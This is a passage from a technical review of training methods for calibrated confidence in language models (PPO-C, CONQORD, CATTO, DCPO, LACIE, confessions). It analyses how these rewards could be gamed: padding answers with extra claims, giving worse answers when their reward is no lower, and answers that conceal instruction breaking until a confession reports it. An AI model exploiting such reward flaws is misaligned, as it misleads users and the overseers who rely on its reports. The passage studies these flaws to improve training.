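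Mistral had a low ECE of 0.02, but the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was only 0.15. For well-calibrated confidence, that correlation equals the standard deviation of confidence divided by that of correctness. With 33% of answers right, the standard deviation of correctness is 0.47, so that of confidence was only about 0.07, which means Mistral had learned to give nearly every answer a confidence of roughly one in three.

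Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, work with token probabilities instead of stated numbers. They add a calibration loss to DPO with a weight of λ = 0.1. For each token of the preferred response, the loss is

z(1 − c) + (1 − z)c

where c is the probability of the model's most likely token and z stands in for the chance that this token is right. They compute z by applying the sigmoid function σ to the probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest rival. For the rejected response, they use 1 − z in place of z.

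In an illustrative run, ECE was 18.10 percentage points before DPO, 19.45 after DPO and 17.57 after DPO with CATTO. In the full results, for Qwen3-4B on five data sets, DPO left average ECE almost unchanged and CATTO reduced it by more than in the illustrative run. Average ECE was 25.1 points after supervised fine-tuning, 25.0 after DPO and 21.2 with CATTO, while average accuracy was 70.0% after DPO and 70.5% with CATTO. After training on general exam questions, average ECE on the other data sets was 22.2 points with CATTO and 27.9 with DPO.

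CATTO also made the probabilities more useful for choosing between answers. When Parikh and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and kept the one with the highest confidence, average accuracy was 66% after DPO and 76% with CATTO.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because ordinary DPO ran for six passes over its data, while CATTO ran for two passes over 500 pairs, the setting that worked best. Lighter preference training could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, since CATTO's ECE was also lower than the model's ECE before DPO.

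CATTO also hasn't shown that it can balance calibration against what raters like. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, wrote the responses, and Parikh and colleagues marked a response as preferred if its final answer matched the answer key. In one data set the answer key was a human preference between two summaries, but the model had to predict which summary the raters chose rather than write something they would like. A preference for assertive wording therefore had little chance to enter the training signal.

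### Why linear terms favor 0 or 1

The terms added in PPO-C, CONQORD and CATTO all multiply confidence by another quantity, and none includes a squared term that would penalize exaggeration more heavily as it grows. For a fixed answer, the reward is linear in confidence, so it is highest at one end of the confidence range.

In PPO-C, the reward increases with stated confidence if the answer's score is above the running average. In CONQORD, the summed reward increases with confidence if the answer's quality is above the average of the responses it is compared with. Under both methods, an answer slightly above average earns the most reward with a confidence of 1, and one slightly below average earns the most with a confidence of 0.

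The problem is smaller for answers that score near the average, because their reward changes little with confidence. Under PPO-C, raising confidence from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.08 to the reward if the answer is 0.1 points above average and 1.6 if it is 2 points above. With a drift penalty of τ = 0.1, the smaller gain would only about double the odds of the model stating 1 rather than 0.6. The model can therefore still state intermediate confidence, but the value depends on the drift penalty and the starting model, and nothing ties it to p.

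Training stopped well short of pushing stated confidence to 0 or 1. Mistral's stated confidence under CONQORD clustered around a third. After PPO-C, Llama 3 had an ECE of 0.05 on common-sense questions, with 77% of its answers right and an AUROC of 0.58. A model with the same accuracy and AUROC that stated only 0 or 1 would have had an ECE of at least 0.19. Longer training or a weaker drift penalty could make the outcome worse, but neither paper tests this.

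PPO-C can also remove the incentive to improve an answer. At c = 0, its reward is s − (s − m) = m, however bad the answer is, so a model that expects a below-average score gains nothing by improving the answer until it passes the average. If the multiplier were above 2, a worse answer would earn more. CONQORD's formula appears to reward worse answers in this way. If the sum covers the 32 responses in a training batch, better quality lowers the total reward whenever stated confidence is more than 0.08 below the batch average. Accuracy mostly held up, so the models did not exploit this much, and the code may scale the sum down. Zephyr's five-point drop is consistent with such an exploit, but with eight comparisons it could also be chance.

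In CATTO's appendix, Parikh and colleagues explain that penalizing the absolute difference between confidence and a right-or-wrong outcome drives confidence to 0 or 1. To prevent this, they replace the outcome with the continuous value z and correctly prove that |c − z| is lowest at c = z. But the loss they train on has the same form as the absolute-difference penalty worked out earlier. With z = 0.6, |c − z| is lowest at c = 0.6, while the training loss keeps falling until c = 1.

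In fact, z changes with the model's probabilities, but this doesn't fix the loss. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the likelier one is right 60% of the time. Averaged over right and wrong cases, the loss on the preferred response falls from 0.50 at c = 0.6 to 0.45 at c = 1.

The pressure is small for several reasons. The difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so z lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The slope of the loss, 1 − 2z, therefore never exceeds 0.46 in absolute value, and λ reduces it tenfold. Where the preferred and rejected responses begin with the same words, their calibration terms add up to a constant and have no effect.

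Parikh and colleagues also tested a log loss that is lowest at c = z. Its average ECE was 22.1 points, close to CATTO's 21.2, and it did worse than CATTO on unfamiliar data. The linear form therefore did no visible harm in these short runs, but they didn't test it against a proper score for p. A target that can't go above 0.73 is too low for an answer the model gets right 95% of the time.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

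DCPO, the method of Ma and colleagues described earlier, trains the answer and the stated confidence on separate rewards instead of a weighted sum. The answer tokens never receive the calibration reward, so the model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

The calibration reward is −|c − target|, where c is the stated confidence and the target mixes the response's own outcome with the share of right answers among eight responses to the same question. An absolute difference is normally an improper scoring rule, but the mixture reduces the distortion. Suppose the response has a 0.6 probability of being right, the group's share of right answers is also 0.6, and the two parts have equal weight. The target is then 0.8 if the answer is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. The average error is lowest at c = 0.8, which is too high but closer to 0.6 than the value of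 1 that the outcome alone would favor.

Using only the group's share would remove this distortion but give every response to a question the same target, even if the model could tell its good answers from its bad ones. The table shows each part's effect, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Target uses only the response's own outcome | 58.7% | 0.138 |
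| Target uses only the group's share | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| No separation of the two rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The version that should, in theory, push confidence to the extremes had a lower ECE than the one with the less distorted target. Extreme confidence does little harm to calibration when a model can nearly always tell whether its solution works, which may be more common in mathematics than with obscure facts. Separation itself made the largest difference. RLCR had an ECE of 0.139 on these benchmarks, so DCPO's advantage over it is more in accuracy than in ECE. On three programming benchmarks, DCPO was as accurate as correctness-only training (51.5% versus 51.4%) and had a lower average ECE (0.175 versus 0.287).

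Ma and colleagues reward verified correctness, but their design would be easy to adapt to human preference rewards. The reward model would score the answer with the confidence number deleted, as in PPO-C, and that score would train only the answer. A Brier reward would train only the number. This would remove both the bonus for high numbers and the upper limit on λ. A model could still write "definitely" in its answer and "60%" beside it, because the preference reward would continue to discourage hedges in the text.

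Calibration is also difficult in longer responses. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B split its responses into claims and state its confidence in each, then checked every claim against search results. They first tried a joint reward that summed the scores of all claims, where each claim earned a point if correct, plus a Brier term for calibration, minus a small fixed penalty. With this reward, about 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9.

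They give two reasons. First, high confidence became less risky as training made more claims correct. Second, GRPO compares whole responses, whose claims differ, so differences in content affected the reward much more than differences in calibration. Suppose a response makes ten claims at a confidence of 0.9 when 70% of such claims are right. Lowering every confidence to 0.7 would add 0.4 to the expected reward, while turning a single wrong claim into a right one would add 1.8.

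The joint reward has another flaw that they don't discuss. With the penalty of 0.6 per claim used in their main experiments, the joint reward equals the RLCR reward plus 0.4 for every claim. Even a false claim with a confidence of 0 adds 0.4, so a model can increase its reward by padding its answer with extra claims.

Their alternative trains the model in stages. They first teach it the format. Then they take a response, have a larger model rewrite only its confidence levels to match the search results, and use DPO to train the model to prefer the corrected version. Both versions make the same claims, so differences in content don't affect the preference signal. A final stage uses GRPO to make the claims more accurate and leaves the confidence tokens out of the update. The table shows results on FactBench, a set of open-ended factual prompts.

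| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format training only | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward, version with the best AUROC | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| Separate stages, after the DPO stage | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| Separate stages, complete | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

Separating the rewards was not enough to improve AUROC, which was 0.602, no better than before, when Liu and Wang trained for calibration alone with GRPO. The improvement came from the matched pairs. However, the joint reward produced the better Brier score, so the argument against it depends on treating AUROC as the more important metric. The DPO stage also made the Brier score worse, as one would expect when the preferred number in each pair is always the one closer to the outcome.

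A preference reward has a wider range of scores, so it would probably outweigh calibration even more. One remedy would be to hold an answer fixed, sample several confidence numbers for it and compare only those. All of the samples would then share one outcome, so the developer would have to avoid GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

OpenAI's confessions method, from 2025, separates the signals more completely. After answering, the model is asked to report, in a second output, any way the answer broke its instructions or misled the user. The reward for this confession depends only on its honesty and never changes the reward for the answer. This resembles the protected channel that Parris proposes, and the main answer can still please raters without making the confession less honest. When OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking this way, the confessions often reported faults that the answers had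 concealed, and training made them modestly more honest. But a confession can report only problems that the model has some sign of, and a confession that an answer was a guess doesn't show whether its chance of being right is 30% or 70%. Users who read only the main answer would see no change.

### Rewarding answers that a listener rightly accepts

LACIE, which Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal introduced in 2024, trains a model on whether listeners believe its answers when they should, rather than on which answers people like. A speaker model answers trivia questions, and a listener model accepts or rejects each answer based on its wording. DPO then trains the speaker, using right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected as the preferred examples. The method covers everything that conveys confidence, including tone and supporting detail, which a reward on c would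 miss.

People also accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model, and about as many right ones. The model hedged more when it was likely to be wrong, and sometimes declined to answer.

LACIE needs questions with known answers, and its goal is a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the speaker earns a point when the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, and the listener accepts with probability a. The expected reward is

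pa + (1 − p)(1 − a) = 1 − p + (2p − 1)a

which rises with a whenever p is above one half. Like the linear terms, it gives the speaker a reason to sound fully convincing at p = 0.6. That suits a listener who would act on any answer more likely right than wrong. A doctor who needs to be 95% sure would have to train the speaker with a stricter listener, or ask it for a calibrated number.
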